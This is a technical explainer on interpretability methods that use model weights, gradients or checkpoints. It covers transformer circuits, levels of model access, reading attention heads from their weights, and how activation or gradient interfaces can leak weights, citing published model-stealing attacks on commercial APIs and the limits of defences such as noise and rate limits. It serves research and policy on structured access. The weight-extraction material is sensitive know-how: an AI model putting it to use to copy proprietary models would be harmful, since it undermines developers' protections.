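# Interpretability methods that need a model's weights or training checkpoints

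## Weights, activations, gradients and checkpoints

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a program made mostly of multiplications and additions, and its weights (or parameters) are the fixed numbers used in that arithmetic. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well on a huge number of examples. The developer then has a network that works but no explanation of why, and interpretability researchers try to find one.

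A lot of interpretability work consists of running a model on some text and recording the values it computes. Other methods involve reading or changing the weights, training the model further, or comparing copies saved at different points in training. This is awkward for anyone outside the companies that build the most capable models, since those companies mostly keep the weights private. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and early 2023, of which 25 were about interpretability. In 14 of those 25, the researchers had internal access to the model, meaning that they or their organisation had built it. Another nine used open-source models, two used a mixture, and none relied on a remote interface alone.

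An outsider can study any model whose weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best public ones on prominent benchmarks, so outsiders lose less by studying public models than one might guess. But studying a public model doesn't answer questions about a particular closed one. Whether a remote service could supply enough of a closed model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's machines depends on what "internals" means, and people use the word for several quite different things.

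### What happens inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that suits reverse-engineering. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by looking up the vector for each token in the text.

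That vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is just the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then an MLP layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 such pairs. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token position to another. Every head has four weight matrices of its own, for queries, keys, values and output (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). With x_i for the residual stream at position i, a head does this:

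1. It computes a query W_Q x_i for the current token, and a key W_K x_j for that token and each earlier one.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply matching entries, add up the results), which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention pattern.
3. It computes a value W_V x_j for each of those tokens and averages the values, using the shares from step 2.
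4. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues' useful observation is that the query and key matrices only ever act as a pair, and so do the value and output matrices. The product of the first pair, W_Qᵀ W_K, is the QK circuit, and it sets which earlier token the head attends to. The product of the second pair, W_O W_V, is the OV circuit, and it sets what the head writes when it attends to a token. Both products stay the same whatever the text is. The attention pattern is different for every text. (As Bucknall and Trager note, some people call the pattern "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because it is an activation and has to be computed afresh each time.)

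The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (setting negatives to zero, for instance), then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the residual stream vector.

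After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The full computation from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

A model with no layers is a good first case because it consists only of an embedding matrix followed by an unembedding matrix. Multiplying these matrices gives a table that scores every possible next token after every possible current token, so a researcher can look up how strongly the model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" without running it. Real models are harder to analyse. Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered toy models of at most two layers, leaving out MLP layers, biases (constants added after a multiplication) and layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer). They considered the last two omissions superficial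 but called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness of their work.

### The same layer seen four ways

Each matrix above multiplies a vector, so one small linear layer is enough to show what a researcher might be given. A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have weights 2 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row. For the input (1, 2), the first output is 2×1 + (−1)×2 = 0 and the second is 0×1 + 3×2 = 6.

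Suppose the right answer was (1, 4), so the errors are −1 and 2. The loss is a single number for how wrong the model is. If we use half the sum of the squared errors, the loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. A gradient is how fast a chosen output, here the loss, changes as some other quantity changes.

| What the researcher gets | Values here | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | top row 2, −1; bottom row 0, 3 | the saved file |
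| Activations | in: (1, 2); out: (0, 6) | running the layer on this input |
| Gradient with respect to the activations | for the output: (−1, 2); for the input: (−2, 7) | the errors, and the errors multiplied back through the weights: 2×(−1) + 0×2 = −2 and (−1)×(−1) + 3×2 = 7 |
| Gradient with respect to the weights | top row −1, −2; bottom row 2, 4 | each error times each input |

The 7 means that raising the second input from 2 to 2.01 would raise the loss by about 0.07. The 4 means that raising the bottom-right weight from 3 to 3.01, with the input unchanged, would raise the loss by about 0.04. People often say "gradients" without saying which kind they mean. Bucknall and Trager define the term as gradients with respect to weights.

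Only the top row of the table is independent of the input. The other rows describe the layer's response to one input, which can leave much about the layer undetermined. If the top row of weights were two zeros, the layer would still send (1, 2) to (0, 6). The gradient with respect to the weights would also stay the same, since it depends only on the errors and the inputs, but the gradient with respect to the input would change from (−2, 7) to (0, 6). So a researcher who had only the outputs and the weight gradient for this input could not tell the two layers apart, although for a layer this simple a second well-chosen input would be enough to work out the weights.

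Training uses the last row of the table. Subtracting a tenth of the weight gradient from the weights changes them to 2.1 and −0.8 in the top row and −0.2 and 2.6 in the bottom row. The same input now gives (0.5, 5), and the loss falls from 2.5 to 0.625. Developers train a language model by repeating this kind of step very many times, with a loss that is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token.

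A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. The example above has two, one from before the step and one from after. Fine-tuning is more training after the main run, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The weight difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. If the step above counted as fine-tuning, the weight difference would be 0.1 and 0.2 in the top row, and −0.2 and −0.4 in the bottom row.

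### From fully closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues list seven ways developers can release a model. People usually call the first four "closed". An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another.

| Level of access | What users can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application (Midjourney v7) |
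| API access to the model | Send requests from their own code (Anthropic's Claude 4) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Have the model fine-tuned for their needs (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model themselves (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Download all of it, under a licence that limits its use (BLOOM) |
| Fully open | Download, use, change and share all of it freely |

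The biggest increase in access is from the fourth row to the fifth. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on any input and calculate every activation and both kinds of gradient, but having some activations and gradients doesn't automatically provide the weights. An open-weight release may include only the finished model, without checkpoints from earlier in training. Bucknall and Trager list "training snapshots" separately from the ability to inspect a model's parameters.

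Models in the closed rows normally return text. Some developers also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms called logprobs. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Google's Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud service, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. Newer models seem less likely to provide them. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returns them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models don't support logprobs. These are individual users' reports, so they don't establish either company's policy. For Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page of the company's Chinese-language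 documentation, lists the logprobs field as always empty.

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning through its API, which is Bengio and colleagues' example for the fourth row of the table. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, so did those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, but models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers give trusted researchers at least logits and supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI is now reducing access to fine-tuning on its self-serve platform.

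Even where such a service exists, the customer only sends data, and the provider trains the model and keeps the new weights. In the little layer example, the customer could see the output change from (0, 6) to (0.5, 5) but not the four numbers that caused the change.

Policy papers classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they don't all define these terms the same way. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use "white-box" for full access to activations, gradients and logits, plus fine-tuning with a loss function the evaluator chooses. They note that a developer can provide this through an API while keeping the parameters on its own servers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as possession of the trained weights and checkpoints,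 along with the training data and the code pipeline that produced them. An evaluator could therefore have white-box access by the first definition without having the weights.

"Grey-box" is also used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues' grey-box level can include activations from inside the model, whereas the forensics paper's grey-box investigator has logs and prompts from the deployed system but no model internals. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints under black-box access, because they mean that an evaluator can query earlier versions of the model, not open the files. The sources agree that black-box access means inputs and outputs only, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. To decide whether someone can carry out a given method, it's safer to ask which of the four items in the earlier table they can get, for which checkpoints,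 and whether they can change the values as well as read them, than to rely on these labels.

### Methods that reach past activations

Six families of methods use more than recorded activations. Some only read the weights, while others change the weights or need several sets of them.

- **Reading attention heads from weights:** multiply out a head's QK and OV circuits to see which tokens it would attend to and what it would write, before any text goes in.
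- **Splitting weights into parts:** express the weights as a sum of parameter components, vectors in weight space that are each meant to capture one mechanism.
- **Sampling weights near the trained ones:** take noisy gradient steps around the trained weights and estimate from the loss there how complex the model is.
- **Following checkpoints:** apply the same measurement to copies saved through training, to find out when a structure or an ability forms.
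- **Training model organisms:** deliberately give a model a known trait, then test whether methods for finding or explaining that trait succeed.
- **Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning:** subtract one set from the other and work out what the extra training changed.

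## How to tell whether a method needs the weights

It's tempting to reason that if a method uses a model's weights, then whoever runs it must have the weights. That's too quick, because there may be another way to get the same numbers. Suppose a developer offers an activation interface, a remote service that returns activations or lets the user change them while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Some services of this kind might return gradients too. Whether one could replace the weights in a given method comes down to four questions:

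1. What quantity does the method use? It could be an activation, a gradient with respect to an activation or a weight, a weight matrix, a product of weight matrices, or a second set of weights.
2. Can a feasible number of interface calls compute that quantity? Some quantities take a few thousand calls and others take more than anyone could make.
3. Would an interface that allowed those calls reveal the weights anyway? If so, the developer protects very little by keeping the file private.
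4. Could the developer run the method and return only the result? A researcher who wants one number or a short list may not need the inputs to the calculation.

The main complication is that the calls that let an outsider compute something from the weights are often enough to compute the weights themselves, so it is often hard to make a method feasible for outsiders while keeping the weights secret.

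### Recovering a linear layer

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is the input activation, y is the output activation, W is a weight matrix, and b is a bias. Suppose also that the interface lets a user replace x with any vector and read y.

If the user writes the zero vector, Wx is zero and the output is b. If the user writes a basis vector, which has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the output is one column of W plus b. Subtracting b and repeating this for every position gives the whole matrix. The small layer from the previous section had weights 2 and −1 in the top row, 0 and 3 in the bottom row, and no bias. Writing (1, 0) returns the first column, (2, 0), and writing (0, 1) returns the second, (−1, 3).

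This scales up easily. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives typical widths of 4,096 for a transformer's residual stream and 128 for one attention head. That head's value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so it contains 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights. To get all of them, the user needs 4,097 vectors (4,096 basis vectors plus the zero vector). A head computes its values separately at each token position, so an interface that accepted a different vector at each position could handle all 4,097 in one long input.

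The user doesn't have to write anything, because ordinary text also produces pairs of x and y. Each pair gives 128 linear equations in the unknown weights and biases, and least squares finds the W and b that fit all the equations with the smallest total squared error. If the recorded numbers are exact, the answer is exactly right provided that the differences between the inputs span the input space, meaning that no direction is missing from them. This takes at least 4,097 tokens, which a long magazine article might supply.

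The activations a model produces on normal text don't always span the whole activation space. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a residual stream with 768 entries, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that its final vectors effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. Someone fitting a matrix to those vectors couldn't determine what it does in the other 11. This gap gives the developer little protection, because what the matrix does in those directions has almost no effect when the model processes normal text. But it would matter to a researcher who wanted to push the activation in one of those directions and see what happened.

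Paired gradients can also be used to recover W. For a linear layer, the gradient with respect to the input equals Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) times the gradient with respect to the output. In the small example, this turned (−1, 2) at the output into (−2, 7) at the input. Each pair therefore gives equations in W, just as a pair of activations does. For the value matrix, 128 pairs are enough if their output gradients are independent, because each pair supplies 4,096 equations. The bias b doesn't appear in these equations, so it can't be recovered from them.

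These must be gradients with respect to the input of the value matrix itself. The gradient with respect to the layer's weights isn't enough because, as the earlier example showed, it can be identical for two layers with different weights. The gradient at the residual stream is also unsuitable, since it mixes in the effects of the queries, the keys and every other head that reads from the same place.

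### What gets in the way

The recovery above assumes that the user can see the inputs and outputs of a single matrix. An interface might instead return only the residual stream before and after each layer. By the end of the layer, W_O has multiplied the head's averaged values, and the layer has added up the outputs of all its heads. The user then cannot recover W_V from any number of outputs, because doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O would leave all of the layer's outputs unchanged.

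However, the doubling and halving also leave the product W_O W_V unchanged. Researchers generally want to read this product, called the OV circuit, so hiding the separate matrices doesn't necessarily hide what a head does.

Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that, for a simplified model with one attention head, a user who can submit any vectors as tokens can recover the product of the query and key matrices exactly from the model's outputs alone. The number of queries grows with the square of the width, or with width times head width if the head is narrow. For the sizes above, ignoring constant factors, a narrow head reduces the number from about 17 million to about half a million. With several heads, they showed that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, if two heads have identical attention patterns, their combined output can be divided between them in any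 proportion.

Someone can still learn what the layer computes despite this ambiguity. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) studied stacks of attention layers where the user chooses the input vectors and sees every layer's output. They proved that d(2h + 1) + 1 well-chosen inputs determine the function of each layer for almost every setting of the weights, where d is the width and h is the largest number of heads in a layer. With a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, that is 266,241 inputs of at most 129 tokens each, which is a lot but not an unreasonable number for a program to send. They left out MLP layers and layer normalisation, so the theorem doesn't apply to a complete language model.

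Nonlinear layers between the two reading points make recovery harder. If the nonlinear function is invertible, a user who can see the activations at every layer can undo it and solve linear equations again. Sarangi and colleagues showed that the number of inputs then only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. For example, a network with 100-dimensional inputs and two layers of 100 neurons has 20,200 parameters. A user who sees every layer can recover them with 101 inputs, while their theorem for a user who sees only the final outputs requires 40,401.

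ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, isn't invertible. Sarangi and colleagues proved that for any finite set of inputs, there are two different ReLU networks that give the same outputs on all of them. An approximate copy is still possible. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports attempts to extract deep ReLU networks from their outputs. Up to eight weights couldn't be recovered, even with more queries and assuming every earlier layer was known perfectly. But if an interface also returned the values of hidden neurons, every neuron with a positive value would give an ordinary linear equation, and ReLU would be much less of an obstacle.

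Rounding and noise are weaker defences than they appear. If a layer has no bias, each output for a basis vector equals a single weight, so rounding loses nothing when the interface uses the same format in which the developer stores the weights. Rounding has a larger effect on least-squares estimates from natural text. If the recorded activations barely vary in some direction, a small error in the outputs can become a large error in the estimated weights. Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that two deployed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, use logits in BF16, a coarse 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

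If a service adds fresh noise to every call, a user can average it away by repeating the query. The service could instead add the same error each time someone repeats a query. Bhattamishra and colleagues analysed this case for their one-head model and could still guarantee approximate recovery, under some conditions on the size of the weights, if the errors were small enough. The error their guarantee tolerates shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the model's width. So enough noise would defeat their method, but it would also spoil the activations for honest researchers.

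Rate limits have the same problem. A researcher who recorded the inputs and outputs of our value matrix over a million tokens would have more than 200 times the minimum data needed to solve for it, and a limit strict enough to prevent this would also prevent a lot of normal research. The developer would do better to restrict which points in the model the interface exposes.

### What researchers have actually recovered

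*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies what gradients reveal about a model. The motivating case is a company that explains a model's decision by showing which parts of the input mattered most, often using the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a purely linear model with one output, a single such gradient is the list of weights.

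Their theorem is about two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs, h hidden neurons and one output. The user can submit any input vector and get back the output and its gradient with respect to that vector. The hidden neurons' weight vectors must be linearly independent, which means none is a weighted sum of the others. Under these assumptions, on the order of h log h queries are enough, with high probability, to build a network that gives the same output on every input. This number doesn't depend on d, but if the user gets only outputs, their method needs about d times as many queries.

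They also trained copies to match the original model's outputs and gradients. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network (a common design for images) needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when it received only outputs. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image models, gradients reduced the number of queries by only about a factor of 10. Blurring the gradients by averaging them over nearby inputs made practically no difference. These experiments measured the copies' accuracy, not whether their weights matched the original's.

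Charnock and colleagues cite this work when they warn that an evaluator with activations and gradients might recover a model's parameters. The warning is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't extend to modern language models. It assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which is usually impossible even in a single MLP layer because the layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving access through an API, which prevents users from copying the weight file, but they could still solve for a weight matrix W if the API returns the matrix's inputs and outputs.

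The best evidence from commercial models comes from Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the last layer (the unembedding matrix) of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. They had OpenAI's permission but no access to activations or gradients. Their method needed an API that returned logprobs for the top few tokens and accepted a logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

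They recovered the last layer only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix because, much as with W_O and W_V, a change to the layer can be cancelled by a change to the vector feeding into it. After correcting for this, their copy matched the real weights almost exactly. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they extracted only the model's width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost up to $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

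The method recovers only one layer. In LLaMA 7B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues tested it, that layer has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 2% of the total. They saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because those are nonlinear. They also explained that older methods for copying small ReLU networks don't work on commercial language models, partly because the services accept only tokens and return numbers of limited precision. An activation interface could remove both obstacles, so a developer deciding what such an interface should return shouldn't rely much on the one-layer limit.

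Carlini and colleagues write that Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. They don't detail Google's change. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the logprobs its API returns, which users noticed in early March 2024 in the forum threads *Logit_bias does not work now* and *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. This change didn't block another version of the method, which needs no logprobs but takes roughly 15 times as many queries per logit.

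All their versions need the logit bias, though, which Microsoft's documentation for its cloud service lists as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. The restriction on logprobs mentioned earlier may depend on the reasoning effort setting. In another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports still getting logprobs with it set to "none".

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same weakness but recommends leaving the APIs as they were. It argues that customers could use the weakness to notice when a provider has altered a model.

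### Four different needs

A method that "needs the weights" may need to read them, perturb them, update them, or have earlier versions of them. These needs are worth separating because people call each one irreducible (impossible to replace with an activation or gradient interface), and the word means something different each time.

Reading the weights is mathematically the easiest use of them to replace, since enough activations on both sides of a matrix determine it. But the developer can't provide a complete substitute for reading and also keep the weights secret. Suppose a researcher wants the OV circuit of one head, which is the product of two matrices. If the interface exposed the head's input and output, a few thousand calls would reveal the circuit itself. The remaining option is to ask the developer to do the multiplication and return a result such as a list of the tokens that the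 head copies most strongly.

Perturbing means running the model with slightly different weights. A researcher with an activation interface can imitate this without first seeing W. Adding a change D to the weights makes the output (W + D)x + b, which is the old output y plus Dx. So the researcher can read x, calculate Dx, and add it to y. In the small example, with input (1, 2), raising the bottom-right weight from 3 to 3.01 has the same effect as adding 0.02 to the second output.

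This is easy for one matrix, but methods that sample weights near the trained ones typically change a huge number of weights repeatedly. The researcher would have to store a D as large as the part of the model under study and correct every affected layer at every token. Here "irreducible" means that working without the weights would take too much storage and computation. An interface flexible enough to allow these corrections would again expose the input and output of every matrix involved.

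Updating means changing the weights through training and keeping the change. The researcher can do this directly or through a training interface, meaning a remote service like the fine-tuning APIs in the previous section. A training interface can be enough if the method needs only the updated model's behaviour and the service allows the right kind of training. If the method compares the weights from before and after training, the researcher needs to read both sets. So updating is irreducible only in the sense that reading and running a fixed model can't replace a way to train it.

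Earlier checkpoints can't be worked out from the final weights, because many different training runs could end at those same weights. Unless the developer saved a checkpoint, the only way to get it is to repeat the training run under the same conditions. If the checkpoint does exist, the four questions apply to it separately, since a method might need its weights or only its answers to some prompts.

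## Reading attention heads from their weight matrices

A head's QK circuit determines where it attends, and its OV circuit determines what it writes. Each is a product of weight matrices that is easy to calculate but hard to read, because its entries relate directions in the residual stream and nobody knows in advance what those directions mean. Elhage and colleagues extend each product so that its rows and columns correspond to tokens, which people can read.

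### From matrices to tables of tokens

Their simplest useful case is a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer. Call the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U. When a head attends to a token, that token's embedding passes through W_V, W_O and W_U in turn, and each step is just a multiplication. A researcher can do all the multiplications in advance and get two tables for each head:

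- W_U W_O W_V W_E is the OV table. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, giving how much the head raises the logit of the second when it puts all its attention on the first.
- W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E is the QK table. It also has an entry for every pair of tokens, giving the attention score (before softmax) when the first is the current token and the second came earlier.

The model's logits are the sum of the current token's direct effect, W_U W_E, and each head's OV entries weighted by its attention shares. The only nonlinear step is the softmax that computes those shares. If the shares from one run are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so it's reasonable to study the QK and OV tables separately.

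An OV table can be worked out by hand for a vocabulary of "France", "Paris" and "tea", a residual stream with two entries, and a head with a width of one. The embeddings are (2, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 0) for "tea". The value matrix is the single row (1, 1), so the three tokens have values 2, 1 and 1. The output matrix is the single column (1, 2), so the head writes a token's value times (1, 2).

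The unembedding matrix has the rows (1, 0) for "France", (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "tea". Their dot products with (1, 2) are 1, 3 and −1. Each entry in the table is the value of the token attended to times one of these three numbers:

| Token attended to | Effect on "France" | Effect on "Paris" | Effect on "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Paris | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| tea | 1 | 3 | −1 |

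If the head puts all its attention on "France", it adds 6 to the logit for "Paris". If it puts half its attention there, that token contributes 3. Every row is a multiple of (1, 3, −1), because a head of width one can write in only one direction.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but it contains much less information than its size suggests. The typical head in Elhage and colleagues' models had a width of 64 in a residual stream of 768, so its value and output matrices together had 98,304 weights.

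### What the largest entries show

2.5 billion numbers are too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest ones. Combining the two tables gives patterns they call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token (after any gap), and a next token that the head makes more likely. Most heads in their one-layer models mainly copied, meaning they attended to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raised its probability.

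Some heads do a subtler kind of copying, in which the repeated word is split into different tokens. The name " Ralph" with a space in front is often a single token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

The tables also reveal mistakes. A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table links "keep" to the current token and the OV table links "keep" to the next token, but nothing in the head links all three. It would be hard to write a prompt that tests for this unless you already suspected it. Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were very common when they examined the weights.

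Reading a single entry is risky because tokens and heads are correlated. If two heads usually attend to the same token, training can put the whole effect in one of them, leaving the other with an entry near zero even though it could have produced the same effect. Regressions with correlated variables are hard to interpret for the same reason. QK scores also aren't comparable across current tokens. Adding 10 to every score for one current token leaves its attention pattern unchanged, so a large score may mean nothing until you compare it with the others for that token.

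Layer normalisation further complicates reading heads from their weights. Before each layer reads the residual stream, normalisation subtracts the vector's average, divides by its spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division is the same for all inputs, so researchers can fold it into the neighbouring weights. The division scales the whole vector by an amount that depends on the input. This stretches or shrinks a row of the OV table without changing the order of its entries, so the lists of top tokens stay the same. But it makes the importance of paths through different layers hard to compare.

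A table of token pairs is of little use for describing a head that always attends to the previous token, because that head selects tokens by position, whatever they are. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, so a complete description needs a separate QK table for every distance. A single OV table still covers every distance, because the rotation applies only to queries and keys.

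### Using eigenvalues to detect copying

Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to summarize an OV table, which avoids searching through billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, which is roughly what copying is. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive stands out.

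By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which matched what they saw when they inspected the tables. The calculation takes little compute because the matrix products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the computer can work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 table.

The toy head shows how the measure can mislead. Take the mixture (1, 3, −1), meaning one part "France", three parts "Paris" and minus one part "tea". Its value is 2×1 + 1×3 + 1×(−1) = 4, so the head writes 4 times the same mixture. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 4, so it would count as a copying head under the test. But the head promotes "Paris" most strongly whatever it attends to, and "tea" lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues warn about cases like this. They also looked at the diagonal of the table, where each token affects itself,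 and found mostly positive numbers. This isn't independent evidence, since the diagonal entries always add up to the sum of the eigenvalues (here, 2 + 3 − 1 = 4).

### How one head feeds another

With two attention layers, a head in the second can read what a head in the first wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. To measure the effect on keys, they multiply the later head's QK product by the earlier head's OV product and calculate

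‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. They then subtract the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. A high result means that the later head's keys depend a lot on directions the earlier head writes to.

In a two-layer model, this approach led them to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose "Mr Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Mr". A first-layer head has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Potter" records that "Mr" came before. The induction head's query for "Mr" matches the key at that position, so the head attends to "Potter" and its OV circuit copies "Potter" into the prediction. To test this, they ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow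 which doesn't help with random tokens, but the heads still attended to the right positions.

In this example, composition scores provide information that attention patterns and gradients can miss. The attention pattern shows that the induction head attends to "Potter" but not how it locates that token. Gradients may not help much either, because if a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the keys barely change its softmax output, and the gradient with respect to the keys is small. A gradient-based measure of importance could then miss the first-layer head's role entirely.

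The scores are easy to get wrong, however. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their calculation. Their library had reordered the matrices to save time, as in the eigenvalue shortcut, but reordering can change the Frobenius norm. Their original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

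The formula itself also has two problems, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. A few directions with very large weights can dominate the score, even if the two heads otherwise have little in common. The score also changes substantially under a routine preprocessing step that simplifies the weights. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and measures how much the set of directions one head can write to overlaps with the set another can read from. For GPT-2 Small, whose heads have a width of 64, the result runs from 0 (no shared directions) to 64 (all shared), and random sets average about 5.

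They compared the two scores using an existing study of how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model is given text such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" and should predict "Jerry". They labelled 36 of the model's 144 heads as having known roles and checked whether high-scoring pairs contained these heads. The projection kernel had an average precision-recall score of 0.395, where 1 is perfect. The older composition score had 0.265, barely better than chance, since a quarter of the heads were labelled and random guessing would get roughly 0.25. The projection kernel also scored higher on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

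This test is somewhat unfair, as Yamagiwa and colleagues more or less admit, because it gives a score no credit for finding real connections unrelated to IOI. The projection kernel also missed some known connections, and it assumes that every head has its own key and value matrices. In many recent models, heads share these matrices to make the model faster, which creates many ties in some of the rankings.

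### Mapping what heads do in larger models

The results so far come from small models, most of them without MLP layers. In a full model, MLP layers contain about two-thirds of the parameters. A head in a middle layer also doesn't receive plain embeddings, so it isn't obvious that an OV table built from embeddings is informative about such a head.

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) present MAPS, a method that measures how well a head's weights encode a given relation between tokens. It starts from a list of token pairs that express the relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for country to capital. For each pair, MAPS checks whether the second token is among the k largest entries in the first token's row of the head's OV table. The relation score is the fraction of pairs that pass. For most relations, k was 10, or 25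 for the Llama models because their vocabulary is larger.

A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. This threshold sounds low, so the same test was run on random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

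Comparing a head with random matrices doesn't rule out every other explanation for a high score, though. In the toy table, "Paris" is the top entry in the row for "France", so the head gets a perfect country-to-capital score on that pair. It would get the same score on a made-up relation that pairs "tea" with "Paris". A head that always promotes a few common tokens could look as if it implements a relation with few possible answers, such as noun to pronoun.

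Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to 20 relations in six models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B. To account for the layers before each head, they usually passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before building the table. This correction is crude because it ignores every other layer the head depends on, and they got better results without it for Llama-3.1 70B. Most of the heads that MAPS could classify were in the middle and upper layers. Early heads may work on representations that don't yet correspond to vocabulary tokens.

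They first checked whether the scores predict what heads do when the model runs. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last token, and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix. They then calculated the relation score from these outputs and compared it with the score from the weights. They did this once with the head attending normally and once with the last token forced to attend only to itself.

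| Relation (Llama-3.1 8B) | Correlation, attention forced | Correlation, normal attention |
|---|---|---|
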